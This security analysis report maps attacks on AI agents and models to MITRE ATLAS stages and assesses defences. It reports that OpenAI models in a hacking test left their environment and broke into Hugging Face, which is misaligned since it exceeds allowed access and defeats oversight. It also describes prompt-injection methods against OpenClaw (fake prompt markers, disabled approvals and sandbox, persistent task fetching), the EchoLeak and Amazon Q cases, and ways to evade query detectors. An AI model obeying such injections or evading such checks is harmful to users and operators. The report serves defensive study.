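A researcher published a skill with hidden instructions in a file that the registry did not display. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher used a script to inflate the number, so it doesn't show how many people installed the skill. In MITRE's steps, the agent that followed the instructions was Anthropic's Claude Code, not OpenClaw, so a poisoned skill can affect any agent that can read it. Claude Code asked the user to approve the command, but the command used a web address that resembled the registry's, which made approval more likely.

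The security company DepthFirst found a flaw in OpenClaw that an attacker could exploit with a link, without giving a model any instructions. When the user clicked on the link, a script on the researchers' page made OpenClaw's control page reveal the token that proves the user's identity. The script used the token to connect to OpenClaw on the user's computer, switched off the requests for approval, and moved OpenClaw's commands out of their sandbox, a restricted environment meant to protect the rest of the computer. According to MITRE, all this took milliseconds. An attacker could use similar steps on many programs with a web control page, but the result was worse with OpenClaw because it is designed to run commands.

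The security company HiddenLayer took control of OpenClaw through a web page that a user asked it to summarise. The researchers had learned from OpenClaw's public code which markers separate the user's messages from retrieved text. They put imitations of these markers on the page, so the model treated some of the page's text as a message from the user and some as its own reasoning. OpenClaw then downloaded and ran the researchers' script. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw did not have to ask the user for approval.

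The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of every session. From then on, a greeting from the user made the agent fetch a list of tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out. By default, OpenClaw also works through this file every 30 minutes. The researchers could change the list at any time, so they no longer had to plan everything in advance, as they would with a single email.

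### Chokepoint techniques

MITRE's team coded each attack in ATLAS and combined the results in a graph of attack paths, similar to an Attack Flow diagram. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team used both to deduce "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The techniques identified in the investigation are direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation (making an agent use one of its tools) and Modify AI Agent Configuration. The table shows where they occur in the July 2026 coding.

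| Technique | Control pages | Skill | Link | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, either kind | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these techniques occurs in all four attacks, so "frequent techniques" would be a more accurate name than "chokepoints", which normally means places that every route passes through. Prompt injection and tool invocation occur in the same three attacks because an injected instruction does little damage until the agent acts on it. A defender who could block both tool misuse and configuration changes would have interrupted all four attacks.

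MITRE doesn't say how often a technique must occur to qualify. Modify AI Agent Configuration occurs in two attacks, but so does the use of a misleading web address, which MITRE left out. The sample is also small and covers one product over ten days. It may mainly reflect which parts of OpenClaw researchers examined first.

### Demonstrations and malicious use

Researchers carried out all four attacks, although MITRE describes its subject as "critical incidents". PromptRiskDB labels the link attack, the control pages and the web page as exercises, and MITRE describes the skill as a proof of concept. The control pages were a borderline case because O'Reilly had no hostile purpose, but the pages and keys belonged to real users.

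The skill registries provide better evidence of malicious use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. One actor, who imitated known brands, had published 54.1% of them, about 85 skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. These figures count published skills, so they don't show how many people installed a malicious one or lost anything as a result.

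Two other ATLAS cases involve hostile actors. In AML.CS0053, someone published a tool that let agents send email through the company Postmark. Once people were using it, the publisher released an update that secretly sent the publisher a copy of every email. This attack needed no prompt injection because the tool's own code did the copying.

In AML.CS0047, an attacker added a prompt to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. MITRE reports in its final step that the agent deleted them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions an official agent extension whose destructive instruction failed to execute, which is probably the same case. If so, MITRE's final step describes what the attacker intended, not what happened.

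The malicious skills, the Postmark tool and the altered Amazon Q release were all software that people chose to install. EchoLeak and HiddenLayer's web page only required an agent to read something, so they are harder for users to avoid.

### Agent techniques in ATLAS since autumn 2025

ATLAS had few techniques specific to agents before autumn 2025. Zenity, a security company, then worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques, adapted from Zenity's open-source list of attacks on agents. Zenity reports contributing five more to the first update of 2026. The table lists the main additions, with sub-techniques in brackets.

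| Tactic | Proposed by Zenity | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Execution | AI Agent Clickbait | Deploy AI Agent |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning (Memory, Thread); Modify AI Agent Configuration | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| Privilege Escalation | | Escape to Host |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Exploitation for Defense Evasion |
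| Credential Access | RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Exploitation for Credential Access |
| Discovery | Discover AI Agent Configuration (Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions, Activation Triggers) | |
| Collection | Data from AI Services (RAG Databases, AI Agent Tools) | |
| Command and Control | AI Service API | AI Agent |
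| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Machine Compromise (Local AI Agent, AI Artifacts) |

Zenity's fifth contribution in 2026 was AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data or instructions where an agent's tools will find them. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The techniques in the right-hand column are harder to attribute, because Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their work on ATLAS but don't match them to individual techniques.

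Some entries in the right-hand column come from the OpenClaw investigation, which MITRE says produced seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". One of them appears to be Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of a container or sandbox, but it isn't unique to OpenClaw. ATT&CK already had the same technique for ordinary computer systems, and MITRE has since applied the ATLAS version to an exercise against applications built with other AI software (AML.CS0052).

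Zenity sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits when companies see agents as a separate kind of risk. Its article on the 2026 update says that traditional controls are no longer sufficient and that buyers increasingly judge security products by how well they match frameworks such as ATLAS. Judging products this way gives an advantage to companies that help write the frameworks.

Independent work nevertheless supports several of its proposals. Within five months after MITRE added the first 14, O'Reilly had found credentials in agents' configurations, and both DepthFirst and HiddenLayer had changed a configuration as part of an attack. The evidence for AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is weaker, and MITRE still rates it only as Feasible.

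### Whether the old tactic names fit

MITRE does not use AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging, the two tactics that exist only in ATLAS, for EchoLeak or the four OpenClaw cases, although its definitions would have allowed it to. The EchoLeak email reached a model through a product, which counts as AI Model Access, and HiddenLayer tailored its page to OpenClaw's markers, which counts as AI Attack Staging. MITRE instead codes the writing of such prompts as Resource Development, the same tactic it uses for registering a web address. It hardly needs the two ATLAS tactics for attacks that work by writing to an agent, though they suited attacks that involved querying a model and training a proxy.

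Privilege Escalation also fits poorly, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction often gains no new permissions. It uses the ones it already had on the attacker's behalf. MITRE codes the use of the agent's command tool as Privilege Escalation in the skill case but as Execution in the web-page case, though the agent did much the same thing in both. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral describe "full privilege escalation", but MITRE records no such step.

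Persistence also means something different here, because the EchoLeak email achieved it by sitting in the mailbox, before Copilot had followed any of its instructions. In most ordinary intrusions, the attacker first runs code and then tries to keep the access.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) rearranges the stages of an attack into seven for prompt-based attacks: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Reconnaissance, Persistence, Command and Control, Lateral Movement, and Actions on Objective. Reconnaissance comes third because the hijacked agent explores the system from inside, which would be Discovery in ATLAS. Privilege Escalation means jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), which MITRE codes as Defense Evasion in the web-page case. Evasion is not a separate stage because it can be part of any of the others. The paper notes that the boundaries between its stages are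 not always sharp.

*SoK* (2026) goes further and leaves stages out of its classification. It sorts injections by how they influence the model, for example by overriding earlier instructions or assigning the model a role. This is useful for building a filter for incoming text. But the classification doesn't cover persistence or lateral movement, so it can't be used to distinguish an injection that leaks one answer from one that takes lasting control of a computer.

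The older tactic names fit better when an agent carries out an intrusion step by step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, including reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement. The stages remained separate because the models weren't following planted instructions and chose each step as they went, as a human intruder would.

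### Describing permissions and data flows instead

Critics of ever-longer lists of techniques can argue that the harm depends less on the message than on what the agent is able to do. Let *U* mean that an attacker's text can enter the model's input, *R* that the agent can read confidential data in the same session, and *O* that its output can reach the attacker. Data theft of the EchoLeak kind requires

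*U* ∧ *R* ∧ *O*,

where ∧ means "and". Removing any one condition stops the theft, however cleverly the attacker has worded the message. Of the four obstacles in EchoLeak, the classifier addressed *U* and the other three addressed *O*. Nothing limited *R* when an outsider's email was in the input, and Copilot could read whatever the employee could. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents and taking the source of a text into account when deciding what the model may access.

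*Compositional Threat Analysis* applies the same reasoning to destructive attacks. An agent can't erase data that its software gives it no way to reach, and a backup that nobody can alter will survive even if the agent obeys the attacker. The paper also describes a test in which a message spread from one agent to another. The most specific defence based on instructions to the model reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, while sandboxing stopped the spread. But none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

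The choice of model also matters. The same paper reports results from a NIST evaluation of models from 2025, which measured how often an agent attempted a harmful action after an indirect injection.

| Model | Sending out credentials | Sending phishing messages | Downloading or running malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, average | 4% | 3% | 4% |

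An attempt counted even if the tools blocked the action. An attacker can send many messages, and at a rate of 4%, 50 messages would give an 87% chance of at least one attempt if the outcomes were independent (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). A determined attacker would also adapt the messages to each model, which the evaluators didn't do. Permissions still matter with a resistant model, because they determine what happens when it does attempt the action.

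But a description of permissions doesn't show the order of events, so an investigator can't use it to work out what an attacker did. It can also go out of date during an attack. A diagram of OpenClaw's permissions would have included the approval requests and the sandbox, but DepthFirst's script switched off both before running its commands. Defenders can record that step as Modify AI Agent Configuration. An organisation also can't always remove one of the three conditions, because an email assistant that can't read outside mail or internal documents is much less useful.

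MITRE's own recommendations narrow the gap between the two approaches. The techniques in its OpenClaw investigation identify where an attack happened, but for many of them MITRE advises limiting the agent's permissions or controlling data flows by preventing the agent from using tools on untrusted data. OpenClaw (2026) had already combined the two approaches in a draft threat model dated 4 February, five days before MITRE's investigation came out. The draft uses ATLAS to describe the attacks and data-flow diagrams to show how information moves through the agent.

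## Which stages a defender can see and interrupt

A defender can interrupt an attack stage only if that stage touches a system the defender controls or watches. The table shows where each stage of eleven attacks took place. For the exercises, it shows where each stage would take place if a real attacker repeated the researchers' steps against a victim.

| Attack | Attacker's machines | Third party's service or public source | Victim's system | First sign for the victim |
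|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance detector | AI Model Access, Discovery, Resource Development, AI Attack Staging | Reconnaissance | Defense Evasion | A file on a customer's computer |
| Translation services | AI Attack Staging, Impact (the finished copy) | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | AI Model Access, Impact (mistranslations) | A query |
| Azure service | AI Attack Staging (crafting) | Reconnaissance | Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging (testing), Impact | A login |
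| Shanghai face checks | Making the videos (not coded) | Reconnaissance, Resource Development (purchases) | Resource Development (new accounts), AI Model Access, Initial Access, Impact | A new account |
| Tay | None coded | AI Model Access, Impact (both on Twitter) | Initial Access, Persistence | A message |
| VirusTotal | AI Attack Staging | Resource Development, Initial Access | Persistence | An uploaded file |
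| Distillation of Claude | Impact (training) | Resource Development (resold access) | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, Defense Evasion, Exfiltration | A new account or a query |
| ShadowRay | None coded | Second Initial Access (possible) | Reconnaissance (scans), Initial Access, Collection, Credential Access, Exfiltration, Impact | A scan or a submitted job |
| LiteLLM gateway | None described | Collection (hosted database) | All other stages | A command that the gateway starts |
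| EchoLeak | Resource Development | Initial Access to Exfiltration (Microsoft's cloud) | Impact | An email |
| OpenClaw web page | Resource Development | Reconnaissance, Discovery (public code) | Defense Evasion, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control, Impact | A page that the agent fetches |

Reconnaissance and Resource Development left most victims with no record, because the attackers read public documents, bought goods from strangers or worked on their own computers. Much of AI Attack Staging was also hidden. Cylance could not see how often the researchers scored a file, because the scoring component ran on the researchers' own machine. The first visible sign was often a query, a login or a piece of content, and by then the attacker had finished most of the preparation.

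Attackers sometimes prepare by testing on the victim's system. The Azure team tested its inputs on the live model, and one company sent Claude over 12,000 trial requests before its main campaign. A defender who recognises such tests can act before the main attack.

When a stage of an attack runs on a third party's service, the target may not hold the records of it. An employer hit by EchoLeak would have needed Microsoft's logs to learn what Copilot had retrieved. In the VirusTotal case, McAfee noticed the surge in uploads, but the altered files threatened every company that trained detectors on them.

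### Limits on queries and answers

The simplest defence against copying is to limit how many queries each account may send. The accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. With a limit of 100 per account, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000 to collect the same number of exchanges. That would have raised their costs, but it would also have shut out many honest customers.

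Copiers can also avoid any single counter. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity. If one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another.

The number of queries an attacker sends is a poor guide to how much they have gained by copying a model. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the answers of a large one. With the simplest method, the copy's average accuracy on six tests was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The small model could already follow instructions before this training, so the flat scores may mean that the answers taught it little, and they don't prove that 100 queries are enough to steal a model's abilities.

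A service can also reveal less in each answer. Without the scores in the email headers, the ProofPoint researchers would have had much less to train their copy on. For image classifiers, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) explains that an attacker who sees only the final label can still find a misleading image but needs many more queries. Against an undefended model, one such attack took about 20,000 to 24,000 queries and another took about 30,000 to 35,000. Hiding the scores slows the attacker, who must send a long series of similar images that a detector can look for.

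Language models are harder to protect this way because customers pay for detailed answers. OpenAI withheld its models' reasoning, and the July campaign was an attempt to extract it.

Altering the answers, as the Berkeley researchers proposed for translation, had small and uneven effects in the 2026 benchmark. Liu, Zhao and their co-authors tested three ways of altering answers against three copying methods. The largest drop in a copy's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, from 63.3% to 59.8%. The same alteration raised the accuracy of another method's copy from 57.7% to 58.3%.

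### Detecting a search for misleading images

An attacker who uses queries to find an image that fools the model usually sends many versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for these sequences instead of judging each image alone. The first detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

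A later detector, Blacklight, compares each image with recent images from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes called hashes from many segments of the image, and rejects the image if too many of its hashes match those of an earlier one. In its designers' tests, no attack succeeded.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that a detector's rejections help the attacker. The attacker first sends images with varying amounts of random change to learn how different two images must be to avoid rejection, then keeps every later query just beyond that distance. The best versions of this attack raised the success rate against four detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

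Lee and colleagues responded with a two-phase detector. The first phase looks for similar images but adds secret randomness to the comparison, which makes the limit harder to learn. The second examines the model's scores over time. An attacker chooses each image based on the previous answers, so successive scores are related, whereas stills from a security camera may look alike without any such relation. The table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind the detectors flagged in the test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

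| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With Blacklight, the defender had to choose between false alarms and missed attacks. The second phase removed that choice in this test.

Lee and colleagues also tried Feng's adaptive method. Within 50,000 queries, it never beat the first phase of their new detector, but it beat Blacklight on ImageNet in 35% or 55% of attempts, depending on the attack. Each figure comes from only 20 images, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Lee and colleagues were also testing their own defence, as Blacklight's designers had, and outsiders later designed an attack that beat Blacklight.

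None of these detectors would have caught the Cylance or translation researchers during their search, because they searched on their own machines.

### Detecting copying

Someone who copies a language model need not send similar queries, so a detector has to compare the whole mix of topics and wording with ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let *k*(*q*, *r*) be high when queries *q* and *r* are similar. For a window of new queries *X* and a sample of ordinary queries *Y*, the detector computes

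*D* = mean *k* within *X* + mean *k* within *Y* − 2 × mean *k* between *X* and *Y*.

*D* is close to zero if both groups come from the same mix, and rises as they diverge. The defender can set the alarm level without any examples of attacks, by comparing many pairs of ordinary samples and choosing the value that *D* stays below for 95% of the pairs.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary windows and caught every window that came entirely from someone copying the model. It also caught 93.7% of windows when copying made up 10% of the queries, and 59.0% when it made up 5%. In a test on five of the datasets, shrinking the window from 1,500 queries to 100 cut detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

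The researchers also let the copier choose queries that resembled ordinary ones. For a model that classified film reviews, this lowered detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. At a share of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the strongest possible evasion.

A patient copier could instead corrupt the sample of normal traffic that the detector uses as its baseline. When copying queries made up 5% of that sample, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%, and the detection rate for windows with the same 5% share fell to 0.3%. This is a form of data poisoning, and the copier could cause it just by starting before the defender collected the sample.

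The October benchmark, which two of the detector's three designers also worked on, gave less encouraging results for the same method. The detector caught all batches from a copier that generated questions from templates and follow-ups, but none from a copier whose queries came mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Two older detectors caught only 5% of the second copier's batches. The test used batches of 50 queries, which partly explains the failure. It measured false alarms on only four ordinary batches.

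The harder case is also more realistic. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, so the queries were ordinary use and their wording would have given no sign of harvesting. A provider can also use evidence that these detectors lack, such as payment details, network addresses and timing. This may help explain why Anthropic reports a far larger cut in harvested data than one would expect from the benchmark.

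### Signatures and origin checks

A publisher can sign a file by using a secret key to compute a code from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. An origin check determines whether the file came from an approved publisher and place. The table shows how both checks apply to attacks on software, models and data. These assessments are inferences from the accounts of each case, not test results.

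| Attack | Would the checks have helped? |
|---|---|
| False "torchtriton" package | Yes, if the software accepted that component only from PyTorch's own source |
| Model replaced with a stolen Hugging Face key (possible in ShadowRay) | Yes, if the owner kept the signing key elsewhere |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Only if the attackers couldn't sign releases |
| Altered Amazon Q release | Probably not, because it came through the official publisher |
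| Postmark tool | Only an origin check that accepted such tools from Postmark alone, because the tool's own independent publisher released the harmful update |
| Tay and VirusTotal | No, because both accepted contributions from strangers |

A signature shows that a file is unchanged since someone signed it, but not that it was harmless at the time. A developer who signs a dataset after collecting it from the web also signs any poisoned comments it contains. Recording the source of every example is still useful, because the owner can then remove everything from a bad contributor and retrain. Tay's owner would have needed such a record to separate the abuse from the other conversations.

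### Logins and exposed servers

Server attacks give a defender the most chances to detect and interrupt them, since nearly every stage runs on the victim's machines. In the LiteLLM case, the earliest strong sign that Microsoft identifies was the gateway starting a command shell or a Python program, which a gateway doesn't normally need to do to pass requests to a model.

The RAGFlow server showed signs of an attack even earlier. It fetched a web address that the attackers had supplied, and from this they probably learned that they could make it send requests. They did not run code on it until several days later, so a defender who watched outgoing connections could have taken the server offline first.

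Both cases also show why ordinary security logs aren't always enough. The RAGFlow attackers' code ran inside the application's process, so Microsoft couldn't tell from its monitoring which flaw they had used. The monitoring had also cut off part of the recorded commands. The Kestra attackers ran one script without saving it as a file and kept the results in Kestra's storage. Investigators need the application's record of requests and tasks as well as the operating system's record of programs.

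Requiring a login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to Ray. It might not have protected LiteLLM or Kestra, because the attackers there probably used flaws that bypassed the login. Keeping all three off the public internet would have kept outsiders from reaching them, but it wouldn't have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases, which the victims installed themselves.

Microsoft recommends both measures. It also advises companies to keep provider keys in a separate secret store and block outgoing connections except to approved addresses. The last step would have blocked all three of the LiteLLM attackers' ways of sending out stolen keys. Microsoft doesn't report how often companies that follow this advice avoid a compromise.

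### Permissions and approval for agents

The strongest reason to limit an agent's permissions is that instructions are hard to separate from data. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites parts of a running program. Decades of patches did not end those attacks, and the lasting remedies were programming languages that rule out the error and mathematical proofs that a program is free of it. Enforcing an agent's limits in software outside the model follows the same reasoning. In the multi-agent test, sandboxing stopped a message from spreading and worked better than instructions.

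Human approval did not reliably stop the published attacks. In the poisoned-skill exercise, the approval request showed a web address that looked genuine. DepthFirst's script turned approval requests off, and neither HiddenLayer's page nor the EchoLeak email triggered one.

An approval request can therefore interrupt an attack only if the agent cannot disable it and the user can tell what the action will do. The request should at least show where data will go and which document or page led to it. The agent's log should record the same details, along with every change to the agent's configuration. An investigator could then trace an action back to an outsider's email even if the agent left the email out of its answer, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

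### What a threat-intelligence record needs

Companies share information about attacks so that others can recognise them, a practice known as threat intelligence. A typical record lists indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file's hash or a server's address. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, March 2026) reviews what such records would need for AI. The table combines the paper's proposals.

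| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Training data, model weights, model design, interface or the software that runs the model |
| Indicators | File hashes, repository names, network addresses, suspicious weights, unusual patterns in data, altered training scripts |
| Behaviour | The attacker's tactics and techniques, as in ATLAS |
| Weakness | What the attacker exploited, and whether it arose in development, training or deployment |
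| Effect | The property harmed, such as accuracy or privacy, and the severity |

File hashes can identify exact copies. The review lists hashes of malicious model files from two Hugging Face repositories, so anyone who downloads one of those files can recognise it. But changing a single byte changes the hash. An attacker can train a model for one more step or save it in another format, and it will behave almost identically but no longer match the listed hash. Hash records can also miss ordinary malware. One program from the LiteLLM attack was not in VirusTotal's collection when Microsoft published its hash.

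Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashes, which give similar files similar codes. A defender counts the positions at which two codes differ and investigates if the number is small. Security companies already use such methods for malware, but the review doesn't test them on models. They may raise many false alarms on models, because a backdoored version of a public model can be almost identical to the harmless original. An attacker may also fool the similarity measure. Lee and colleagues did this to Blacklight, with images that were close to each other but had different hashes.

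Prompts are harder still to match, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways, and the EchoLeak email read like normal business correspondence. Collections of known injections vary in quality. HiddenLayer assessed 11 and recommended four, listed two as usable with caution and did not recommend the other five. One of those five has 602,000 examples with no labels. The actions an injection causes an agent to take, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address, vary less than its wording and may be a better indicator.

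The available records are also limited. AVID's website showed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports when the review was written, and only two reports dated from 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had 1,366 incidents. Its standard fields cover the date, the system, the company using it and the people harmed, but not the attacker's steps. More detailed fields are optional, and contributors often leave them empty.

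### Known attacks and missing records

One objection to defending by stages is that a catalogue can list only attacks that someone has already seen or tried. MITRE, for example, added EchoLeak about a year after its disclosure. Williams-King and colleagues similarly argue that language-model developers block one method of attack while many related ones still work, and that a new attack takes much less effort to create than a new defence. They note that one short phrase overrode the operator's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

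This is a serious objection to using the catalogue as a list of things to block. A filter that recognises the EchoLeak email will probably miss the next one. But a defender can also identify which log would show each stage. A new injection still has to enter the agent's input, and if it is meant to steal data, that data still has to leave the system. Records of retrieved text and outgoing requests can capture both events even if nobody has seen the wording before. MITRE's search for chokepoint techniques follows a similar idea.

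Such an exercise can show a defender what to record and where to look for an attack. In the RAGFlow investigation, Microsoft could reconstruct how the attackers stole keys but not exactly how they got in, so a company running similar software should record more detail about requests to the application. When an attacker copies a translation model, the service's logs cannot cover the training of the copy, so the owner has to look for the attack in the queries.

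Reviewing the stages won't reveal an attack route that nobody has thought of. A company that used only ATT&CK in 2019 would have found no entry that gave it a reason to record queries to its models. The method is most useful when a new attack passes through a known point in an unfamiliar form, such as a reworded email or a retrained malicious model.
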